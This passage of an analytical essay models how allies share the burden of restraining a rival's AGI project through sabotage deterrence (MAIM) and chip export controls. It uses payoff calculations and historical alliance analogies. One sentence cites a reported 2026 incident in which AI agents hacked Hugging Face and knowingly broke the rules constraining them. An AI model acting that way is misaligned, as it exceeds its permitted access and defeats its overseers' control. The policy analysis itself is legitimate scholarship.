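(In the discussion of 1938, *r* stood for the difference that early help makes. Here that difference is *q*₂ − *q*₁.) The ally's expected losses are

joining: *c* + (1 − *q*₂)(1 − *w*)*L*

standing aside: (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *w*)*L*

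nobody attacks: *rL*.

Once the partner has attacked, the ally does better by joining if

(*q*₂ − *q*₁)(1 − *w*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *c* is 10, *q*₁ is 0.3, *q*₂ is 0.7, *w* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.2. The ally expects to lose 37 if it joins and 63 if it stands aside, so it joins. But it would have expected to lose only 20 if nobody had attacked. The ally is chain-ganging in Christensen and Snyder's sense, because it thinks the attack is a mistake but takes part anyway, since a failed attack would be worse still.

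The partner can exploit this. Suppose it has the same costs and chances as the ally but is more pessimistic about the rival, and puts *r* at 0.5. It would then expect to lose 50 if nobody attacked, 73 if it attacked alone, and 37 if the ally helped. It would not attack alone, but it attacks because it can predict that the ally will follow. The ally would like to promise to stay out, but the partner has no reason to believe a promise that the ally would want to break as soon as the attack began.

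If the ally were equally pessimistic, it would want the attack too. It loses 37 in a joint attack, so it prefers one whenever it thinks *r* is above 0.37. Disagreement about how close the rival is to AGI can therefore turn a joint decision into a case of entrapment, even if the allies agree about everything else.

If the partner is very capable (*q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₂ = 0.95) and nobody could repair a failure (*w* = 0), the ally expects to lose 15 by joining and 10 by standing aside. It passes the buck, although it believes AGI would be permanently decisive. Its confidence in its partner plays the same role as British confidence in the French army in the 1930s.

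Finally, suppose an attack is almost hopeless, with *q*₁ at 0.05 and *q*₂ at 0.10. Joining now costs 100 and standing aside costs 95. The ally again stays out, but this time because it thinks joining would do too little good, just as Britain and France abandoned Czechoslovakia because they thought they couldn't save it. The two decisions would look identical from outside. When the attack seems hopeless, a promise of more support from other members might change the ally's mind if it raised the chance of success enough. When the partner seems able to manage alone, the same promise would only make the ally more confident that it wasn't needed.

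### Raising the stakes

Someone who thinks AGI could end a country's independence, or human life, will object that a loss of 100 is far too small compared with a cost of 10. The table raises the loss to 1,000, first with the same cost of joining and then with a cost that rises in proportion. Each cell gives the ally's choice, then its expected loss from joining and from standing aside.

| | *L* = 100, *c* = 10 | *L* = 1,000, *c* = 10 | *L* = 1,000, *c* = 100 |
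|---|---|---|---|
| The ally's help matters a lot | Joins (37, 63) | Joins (280, 630) | Joins (370, 630) |
| The partner hardly needs help | Stands aside (15, 10) | Joins (60, 100) | Stands aside (150, 100) |
| The attack is almost hopeless | Stands aside (100, 95) | Joins (910, 950) | Stands aside (1,000, 950) |

If only the loss rises, the ally joins in every case, even when its help adds just five percentage points to a tiny chance of success. Karl Mueller, who also writes with Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that attackers in general have little reason not to try an attack that requires little sacrifice, however small its chance of success. Some attacks on AI projects would require very little sacrifice compared with an invasion.

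If the cost rises in proportion to the loss, the choices go back to what they were, because only the ratio of cost to loss matters. When the ally's help matters a lot, it joins if the cost is less than 36 percent of the loss. In the other two cases, it joins only if the cost is less than 5 percent. So a belief that AGI is decisive favors chain-ganging only to the extent that it makes the loss grow faster than the cost.

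The harm an ally risks by joining a coalition would probably rise as well. A rival about to gain a decisive advantage would have more to protect and might retaliate more severely. Mueller doubts that the threat of damage in kind would deter a state that was losing the race, since such a state might happily accept the loss of its own AI sector if its rival lost its sector too. To deter a coalition, a rival would therefore have to threaten something worse. If the coalition's members took that threat to mean nuclear war, joining could be almost as harmful as losing the race, and even an ally whose help was badly needed would stay out.

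The burden of an attack also depends on the method. Delaney ranks the ways to attack a project from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, through assassinations and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear detonations. He thinks states are much more likely to use the milder ones. An ally might lend its hackers to one operation and refuse to lend its airfields to another a month later, without having changed its mind about AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible evidence of an intelligence explosion might lead a government to take such a risk again.

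### A failed sabotage is not a lost war

The model so far assumes that if the attack fails, the rival wins unless somebody later repairs the damage. In the first example, the chance of permanent defeat is 20 percent if nobody attacks and 90 percent if an attack fails. This assumption suits 1914 better than AGI. It makes sense when the attack is a war and failure means a beaten army. If Germany had destroyed the French army, France could no longer have helped Russia.

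If a partner's cyberattack on a rival's data center failed, the partner would still have its army, economy and AI projects, and the rival would be roughly where it was before. This is the main difference between an ally's position in 1914 and in a restraint coalition, and it removes much of the reason for chain-ganging.

To see how much, let *s* be the chance that the rival wins for good after a failed attack. Suppose the failure changes nothing, so that *s* equals *r*, which is 0.2. With the other numbers from the first example, the ally now expects to lose

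joining: 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 16

standing aside: 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14

nobody attacks: 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The ally stands aside and is glad that its partner attacked, since 14 is less than 20. It has gone from reluctant follower to free rider, even though its partner, its rival and its belief about how bad losing would be have not changed.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the partner's attack can only help the ally, the ally is already better off standing aside while the partner attacks than it would be with no attack, and it joins because joining is better still. It may wish it didn't have to contribute, but it would not have preferred to prevent the attack. An attack on an AGI project can entrap an ally only if a partner acting alone would leave the ally worse off than if nobody had acted. In the model's terms, (1 − *q*₁)*s* must exceed *r*, or the attack must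 harm the ally in some other way.

Sabotage also gives the ally more time than a war does, so it can wait and help only if the partner's first attempt fails. Suppose a second attempt, with the ally's help, would have a 60 percent chance of success. The ally's expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × (10 + 0.4 × 20), or 12.6, which is lower than its expected loss from joining at once or from never joining. A government that reasoned this way would be practicing limited liability, as Britain did in the 1930s.

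But the second attempt may be harder than the first. Once a rival has discovered one intrusion, it will look for others, harden its sites and move some of its work. If this cut the chance of success from 60 to 20 percent, the ally would lose 18.2 by waiting. It would have done better to join at the start, and better still to stay out altogether. A failed attempt can therefore make the problem worse even if the attacker is unharmed, just as Britain and France's delay in the 1930s gave Germany time to build the Westwall.

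### When an ally could not stay out

A lone attack could leave the ally worse off in several ways, most obviously through retaliation. The ally's decision depends heavily on whether the rival would retaliate against only the states that took part. Suppose that by joining, the ally expects to lose 18 to retaliation and 2 to its own effort, and that a failed attack again leaves the rival where it was. If the rival spares bystanders, the ally's total expected loss is 26 if it joins and 14 if it stands aside, so it stays out. If the rival retaliates against the whole coalition, the expected loss from standing aside rises to 32 while the loss from joining is still 26. The ally then joins, although it would have lost only 20 if nobody had attacked.

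Germany's plan in 1914 had this effect on France, which could not stay out of a quarrel in the Balkans. A rival that understood this logic would do the opposite and promise to spare any coalition member that stayed out. But if the members shared intelligence, networks and bases, they could undermine that promise, because the rival might be unable to tell which of them had taken part. Mueller emphasizes how hard it can be to attribute sabotage and cyberattacks. Secrecy might protect the attacker from punishment, but it could also lead the rival to punish allies that had no part in the attack.

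The link would also return if retaliation destroyed something the ally needed for its own protection. If the partner ran the only AI projects able to keep up with the rival's, losing them would leave the coalition with no way to catch up. If that raised the chance of permanent defeat after a failed attack from 0.2 to 0.8, the ally in the first example would lose 34 by joining and 56 by standing aside, compared with 20 if nobody had attacked. It would join unwillingly, as it did when a failed attack meant losing a war.

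Chips could create the same dependence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which discusses how an AI race could worsen a crisis over Taiwan, notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. If a conflict stopped that supply, it would hurt every government and company that relied on it, including many that had no part in the attack. But dependence alone only gives an ally a reason to oppose the attack beforehand. Once the attack has happened, the ally has reason to join only if its forces or skills could help the sabotage succeed or protect the factories from retaliation, even if losing the chips would hurt it as much as its partner.

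Coalition members could weaken the link in advance by depending less on one another's most vulnerable assets. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, however AGI development proceeds. An ally with spare chips, its own computing capacity and a working defense would have less to fear from a partner's failed attack. It would be harder to drag into a conflict, but also more tempted to leave enforcement to others.

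## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that if a state sought AI dominance, its rivals would wreck the project before it could succeed. A state that expects this has little reason to try. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

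Rivals would fear a project whether it succeeded or its builders lost control of it, so they couldn't just hope that it would go badly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) repeats the central claim that no superpower would stay passive while another turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

MAIM starts with espionage, because a state has to know how far a rival's project has progressed. If the project looks dangerous, the state can try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The later steps are easier to see and more likely to start a war, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attack as a last resort. They also want governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate.

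Proponents of deterrence by sabotage think the threat is credible because a frontier project is usually concentrated in a few large sites, and an attacker only has to disable one essential part for a while. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they believe that sabotage, or the threat of it, would cost a state much less than investing heavily in racing and would be less likely to fail.

MAIM doesn't require an alliance. Each state acts to protect itself, so MAIM could in principle work between governments that don't trust one another.

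### Would sabotage keep working?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take MAIM seriously but doubt that it would last. Wrecking a data center doesn't undo improvements in algorithms and chips, and as these accumulate, a dangerous project will eventually no longer need a huge data center. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI down only for a while.

They also think cyberattacks may stop working. A rich project could use many AI systems to fix its own software, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. Even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks in wartime. If only missiles were left, deterrence would be dangerously unstable. An enforcer with good missiles but mediocre hackers could run out of milder options while its partners still had several.

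Deterrence also depends on shared beliefs. A government will hold back only if it believes its rivals find its project intolerable and will act against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a worry from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Governments will also need to revise any line they draw as AI improves.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces a similar idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that the signatories of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Such schemes assume that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress in time to interrupt it, and that interrupting it would forestall smarter-than-human AI. The first assumption is harder to meet with several enforcers, because they would all have to detect the same progress at about the same time. *Superintelligence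 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments are likely to draw different conclusions about the balance of power.

Better espionage might help with this, but it could also make a catastrophe more likely. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Armstrong and others in which developers who know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety.

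Hendrycks and his coauthors have a partial answer to these problems. Delaney reads MAIM as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, but Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that the impulse to sabotage needs the right stabilizing measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* had suggested that states could keep important AI facilities vulnerable, or give rivals joint control of an off-switch. This would address the worry about hardened projects. But a state would presumably accept it only if its rivals did the same, which would be something close to an arms control agreement.

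Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence. It could lead to nuclear escalation, but so could a race, and they can't say which is worse. It might encourage states to build power-seeking AI to use against their rivals, though states might do that anyway. It could also give safety research and diplomacy more time. They are much more confident about cooperation backed by verification, which shows whether a state is keeping its promises, and by enforcement, which penalizes states that break them. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to matter here.

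### What the payoff tables leave out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with four payoff tables for two states that each decide whether to race. They start with the racing advocates' view and revise it as their argument proceeds. The numbers show only which outcomes a state prefers, not by how much.

| A state's payoff if | Advocates' view | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding deterrence and cooperation |
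|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two versions are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. In the third, a state gains nothing by racing against one that holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back and is better if the other side races, so a cautious government would race. Only the last version is a Stag Hunt, in which trust would be enough for both states to hold back.

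The argument therefore depends on raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. That makes sense as an effect of cooperation, but sabotage should mainly reduce the payoff for racing alone. If it cut that payoff from 4 to 2 in the second version, the result would be a Stag Hunt even without any added benefit from cooperation. MAIM might discourage racing more than the tables imply, as long as somebody carries out the sabotage.

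The tables don't include the decision to sabotage. If there are only two states, the one that isn't racing has to carry out the sabotage itself, but if there are several, each can hope that another will.

Formal work from 2026 doesn't go much further. Roussel and colleagues model two states, and so does *Demonstrating Restraint*. In the second paper's games, a leading state tries to show that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, for example by limiting its own future choices or accepting a loss up front. Its rival sees the signal and chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does, the game ends before the point at which an ally would decide whether to join.

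*The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, comes closer to the problem. It considers the objection that leaders might be unwilling to use military force to enforce an agreement, and answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to follow through. That answer is persuasive for a single enforcer, but it doesn't rule out buck-passing among several. The paper also predicts that coordination will become harder if more countries develop advanced AI or if the world becomes more multipolar.

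In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that MAIM would work like nuclear deterrence. One difference is the free-rider problem. A country that suffers a nuclear attack retaliates on its own behalf, but sabotaging an AI project protects every state that feared it, including those that did nothing.

### When one state is enough, and when it isn't

Suppose *n* states could each disable the project alone, and each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Acting costs a state *c*, and every state loses *L* if nobody acts. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all the states behave alike, each holds back with a probability *h* at which acting and waiting are equally costly:

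*c* = *h*ⁿ⁻¹ × *L*.

The chance that nobody acts is then *h*ⁿ. If acting harms a state a tenth as much as the loss would, this chance is 1 percent with two states, about 3 percent with three and nearly 6 percent with five. Adding states that could stop the project makes it slightly less likely that any of them will.

These numbers are small, and they would be even smaller if *L* were enormous and sabotage still required little sacrifice. So if every government thought AGI would be decisive, at least one would probably act. The greater danger is that governments could put off the decision while they watched one another. Stalin planned to enter the war last and misjudged how long France would hold out. A government that planned to be the last to sabotage an AGI project would likewise have to guess when the project was about to succeed.

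If sabotage needs one state's intelligence, another's access and a third's technical skill, no state can leave its part to the others. With the same figures, each does better by contributing if it thinks the chance that both others will contribute is above 10 percent. States therefore have a strong incentive to join when AGI seems decisive. But a state whose help is indispensable can also block an operation it considers reckless.

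The need to repeat the sabotage has a weaker effect. If each successful attack delayed the project by a year, one state might manage the first few alone, but its partners would have less and less reason to assume it could continue.

Entrapment is most likely when a state can start an attack alone but can't finish it alone, like Austria-Hungary in 1914.

### Three enforcers and one target

This scenario and its numbers are invented. A target state is building AGI. A hawkish state and its two partners, A and B, all believe that AGI would give the target a decisive advantage, and each would lose 100 if the target won for good. The partners put the chance of that at 30 percent if nobody interferes, so each expects to lose 30.

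The hawk begins with covert sabotage, which has an 80 percent chance of success if the hawk acts alone. Each partner that helps would raise that chance by 5 percentage points. A partner that helps also incurs a loss of 10, mostly because of the risk of exposure. Success removes the danger for the time being, while failure leaves the target unchanged. If B stays out, A expects to lose 6 by staying out too (0.2 × 30) and 14.5 by helping (0.15 × 30 + 10). B faces the same choice, so neither helps, and the hawk's sabotage succeeds.

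Buck-passing has done no harm so far, but the partners may learn the wrong lesson from it. Because they have seen the hawk manage alone, they don't share intelligence or prepare for a larger conflict. If the hawk kept the operation secret even from them, they may think the target had technical problems.

The target may not have understood the warning either, since covert sabotage can look like an accident. It could even look like AI systems acting without orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

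A year later, the target has rebuilt the project in better-protected sites, and the hawk no longer thinks covert sabotage will work. The hawk launches an open strike without consulting its partners, who would have given the strike only a 20 percent chance of success. It fails, and the target retaliates against the hawk's bases and data centers, which housed the only AI projects able to keep up with the target's.

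A and B can no longer treat the failure as a return to where they started. They now think the target has a 70 percent chance of winning permanently if neither of them helps the hawk, 50 percent if one does and 20 percent if both do. An ally that helps loses 25. Their expected losses are as follows.

| | B joins | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A loses 45, B loses 45 | A loses 75, B loses 50 |
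| A stands aside | A loses 50, B loses 75 | A loses 70, B loses 70 |

This is another Stag Hunt, in which each partner joins if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

After the retaliation, buck-passing turns into chain-ganging when each partner comes to expect the other to fight. They then join a war over a strike they would have opposed. They would have opposed it even if they had known that both would join after a failure, because they would have expected to lose 36 from the strike (0.8 × 45), compared with 30 if the hawk had done nothing.

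It might not take much to change their expectations. Suppose the hawk used a base on A's territory and the target attacks that base, so that A suffers 10 of the 25 even if it stands aside. A now loses 60 by standing aside if B joins and 80 if B doesn't, so A joins in either case. B can work this out, so it joins too, although nobody has attacked B.

The partners had their best chance to avoid this during the covert stage. They could have offered help on condition that the hawk consulted them, and made its operations depend on their intelligence and bases so that it couldn't easily strike alone. If both had helped, each would have expected to lose 13 in that stage instead of 6. Preventing a strike would have reduced their losses by 6 if both were sure to join afterwards, which is slightly less than the extra 7, but by 26 if both were going to stand aside after a failure. Influence over the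 hawk therefore matters most to partners who don't expect to act together later, and those partners may also find it hardest to agree on the conditions for their help.

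## Allied chip controls and the American-led AI bloc, 2022–2026

Since 2022, the United States and several allies have been trying to slow China's AI development by withholding advanced chips and the machines that make them. Developers train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of these chips, and very few companies can supply them. The United States could not easily cut China off alone, because some of the essential suppliers are in other countries. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the best AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment.

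These allies are helping one competitor, the United States, hold back another, so they aren't a restraint coalition in the full sense. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, repeated President Trump's promise that "we will win the AI race" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Still, the allies' record is the best available evidence of how states share the work of slowing a rival's AI.

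### The allies followed late and partway

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers could still buy similar equipment elsewhere, so American officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls too. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands did the same in September for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines it was already keeping from China.

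Japan's trade minister said the controls were meant to keep the technology out of military use and that they did not single out any country. The Dutch government cited national and international security. Neither presented the controls as a way to stop China from gaining a decisive lead in AI.

South Korea mostly looked for exemptions. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip factories in China. Washington let those factories keep receiving American equipment, first for a year and then indefinitely, but withdrew the open-ended permission in 2025. In Taiwan, TSMC followed the American rules, which also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan's government added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list in June 2025.

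ASML has the most visible losses. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. (The share would also fall if sales elsewhere grew, so the controls may not explain all of this.)

China's clearest retaliation was against the United States. In December 2024, it responded to the chip controls by banning exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to American buyers, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. It later suspended the ban. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect* reports that before a summit in November 2026, Washington urged Beijing to send more rare earths to the United States and to allies such as Japan. This suggests that Japan was also short of rare earths, but not that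 China was punishing Japan for its chip controls.

### What Dutch opposition implies

Some American lawmakers think the allies have left too many gaps in their chip controls. In April 2026 senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allied governments 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt restrictions comparable to America's. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. Zhang notes that the restrictions would also cover repairs and software updates for machines already in designated Chinese factories. The sponsors want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill.

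The Dutch government called the US bid to curb exports by ASML, a Dutch company, "unacceptable" between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 25, during a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Although no published source applies it here, the condition from the discussion of 1938 gives an idea of what a government must believe to oppose the bill over such a sum. By that condition, tightening is worthwhile when *d* × *L* > *c*, where *d* is the amount by which tighter Dutch controls would reduce China's chance of a decisive advantage, *L* is the Dutch loss if China gained one, and *c* is the cost of the controls to the Netherlands.

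Suppose the Netherlands lost the whole $9 billion in sales. This overstates the loss, because ASML would save the cost of making the machines, although Chinese retaliation could add to it. If the controls cut China's chance of leading in AI by one percentage point, they would be worthwhile for any *L* above $900 billion, which is less than the Dutch economy produces in a year. A government that thought a Chinese lead in AI might end its independence would find this an easy decision. Dutch leaders therefore probably don't expect such a lead, or don't think tighter controls would do much to prevent it.

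Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, has given them a reason to think the second. He argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines, in which case *d* could be zero or negative. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, just as governments that wanted to stay out of a war in the 1930s had an interest in believing in strong defenses. The argument could still be right, but China has already worked hard to replace foreign equipment, so it is unclear how much a further ban would speed that up.

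The value of *d* also depends on what other suppliers do. Export controls are the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, in which one state's action is enough. If one country keeps selling a product, the others gain little by giving up their own sales. An ally that wants China's AI slowed therefore has good reason to watch whether its partners, above all the United States, are restricting sales too.

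### Washington's own sales

The United States has not restricted chip exports consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system that would have covered advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers.

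Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Previously, it presumed it would refuse them. A company may ship China no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on H200s that enter the country on their way to China.

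By May 11, 2026, the department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The day after these figures came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the existing restrictions were the right ones.

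Beijing has been limiting imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, so approved sales may not be delivered. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

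Washington has meanwhile tightened its controls on remote access to AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will give Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each.

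European politicians see a double standard in the United States selling chips to China while trying to stop Europe from selling it chipmaking machines. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis as complaining, "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense". The American position has some logic, because a country that buys chips stays dependent on the seller, while one that buys the machines can eventually supply itself. But this logic suits a long industrial rivalry much better than a short race to AGI, because a new machine may take years to add much to China's supply of AI chips, whereas a company can start training on a delivered H200 almost at once. Officials who expected a decisive lead within a few years would presumably guard the chips at least as closely as the machines.

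In Glenn Snyder's terms, the Dutch have reason to fear both entrapment and abandonment. Washington could draw them into a trade conflict with China that they did not choose, then make its own deal with Beijing after they had given up their Chinese sales.

### What the November 2026 declaration requires

The same tension was present when the United States began turning these arrangements into a bloc. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Trump announced the H200 sales the same week, as The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* points out. The Netherlands attended the meetings without joining, but by June 2026 it was a member, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts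 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and mentions critics who find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centered on the United States.

On November 15, 2026, ten of the members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

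Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" in AI supply chains, and affirm that this is "a shared endeavor". They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposes five, on subjects such as supply chains and security. They do not promise to adopt any particular export control or to help a member that China punishes, and they accept no deadline or penalty. The only enforcement they mention is cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own. The text never names China. By comparison, the Franco-Russian convention of 1892 specified the enemy, the trigger for action and the number of troops.

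The signatories refer throughout to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. For some participants, according to a footnote, it simply means artificial intelligence. A technology can qualify as sensitive under the declaration if hostile actors would gain "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" by acquiring it, which is a much lower standard than a decisive advantage.

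VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive AI groupings, even as Washington and Beijing were discussing how to warn each other about AI safety problems.

### Sorting the allies

None of the four main allies made an early, unconditional commitment. The closest category for each is a matter of judgment.

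| Ally | Conduct since October 2022 | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Adopted controls on 23 types of equipment after nine months | Limited liability |
| Netherlands | Adopted controls on some machines after eleven months and resists going further | Limited liability |
| South Korea | Sought exemptions for its companies' factories in China | Buck-passing |
| Taiwan | Left most of the work to American rules, then listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025 | Limited liability |

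These labels fit only if the allies see the same threat as Washington and are leaving Washington to deal with it. That may not be true, at least for the Netherlands. Freedom Bunker quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis as arguing that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China. A government that does not feel threatened is not passing the buck when it declines to help. Vasquez's complaint that nobody can reliably identify buck-passing applies here.

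The official reasons also give the theory little support. The MATCH Act's sponsors say AI is increasingly important to military capabilities, but they also want fair competition among equipment makers. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* presents AI as "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity". Japan endorsed the initiative in a joint text, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that cites prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Helberg comes closest to claiming that AI will be decisive when he calls the race a struggle over the architecture of the 21st century, though he defines winning partly as gaining market share.

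American pressure further weakens the evidence. In 1914 Russia rushed to help France because it feared what a French defeat would do to Russia, but if the Netherlands tightens its controls because the Commerce Department would otherwise impose them, its decision is not evidence of what it thinks AGI would do. The case therefore tests Christensen and Snyder's theory only weakly. An ally that tightened its controls before Washington asked, because its own advisers feared a Chinese breakthrough, would be better evidence.

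### Richey's forecast for Asia

Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applied the theory to American alliances in Asia before chip controls became a major issue. He expected the rivalry between the United States and China to make it harder for allies to stay on good terms with both. In a conflict, they would then have to choose between the errors of chain-ganging and buck-passing. He predicted that they would be more likely to pass the buck, because he thinks defense has the advantage in the region.

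The half-hearted support for chip controls isn't good evidence for his explanation, even though it looks like what he predicted. He was writing about war, and the strength of a partner's defenses has no bearing on whether Japan should license the sale of an etching machine. Berendsen's visit to Beijing also suggests that the allies are still hedging, so the conflict that would force them to choose has not yet come.

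Richey's forecast could also fail if allies came to believe that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Japan might trust its sea defenses to stop a Chinese invasion and still fear a China with AGI. Allies who hold this belief should commit themselves if they think their help matters, and Japan and the Netherlands could reasonably think so because they control chipmaking equipment that is hard to replace. They would then press for stricter controls, and American chip sales to China would alarm them.

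### Joining the likely winner

An ally that expected the United States to reach AGI first might respond in a third way, by bandwagoning. Walt defined bandwagoning as giving in to the most threatening state. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that this definition leaves out states that join the stronger side willingly. Some want a share of the winnings, as Italy did when it declared war on France in 1940. Others are caught between two sides that don't especially threaten them, and mainly want to avoid joining the losing one.

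Schweller suggests the term "predatory buck-passing" for cases where a state profits from someone else's offensive. He also thinks bandwagoning to divert an attack is almost impossible to tell apart from ordinary buck-passing. For example, when Stalin signed his pact with Hitler in 1939, he was both joining the aggressor and leaving France and Britain to fight it.

Schweller complains that Christensen and Snyder ignored the alliance choices of states on the aggressor's side, such as Austria-Hungary, Italy and Japan. This is a little unfair, since they discussed at length why Germany needed Austria. But their theory is meant to explain how states resist a threat, and it explains little about states that hope to gain from one. This gap matters for an AI bloc whose leader is itself seeking dominance.

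Much of Pax Silica looks like bandwagoning for profit. Helberg told reporters that it would give members reliable access to what determines "AI competitiveness", and the signatories in San Francisco spoke of mutually beneficial access to new technology. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have many reasons to want American chips, though their reasons to fear Chinese AI are less obvious than Japan's.

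Membership has given signatories little protection from American rules, however. Four days after the declaration, the rule on remote computing took effect, along with new license requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both signatories. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), some Israeli chip designers also face immediate disruption because companies based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's main exemptions.

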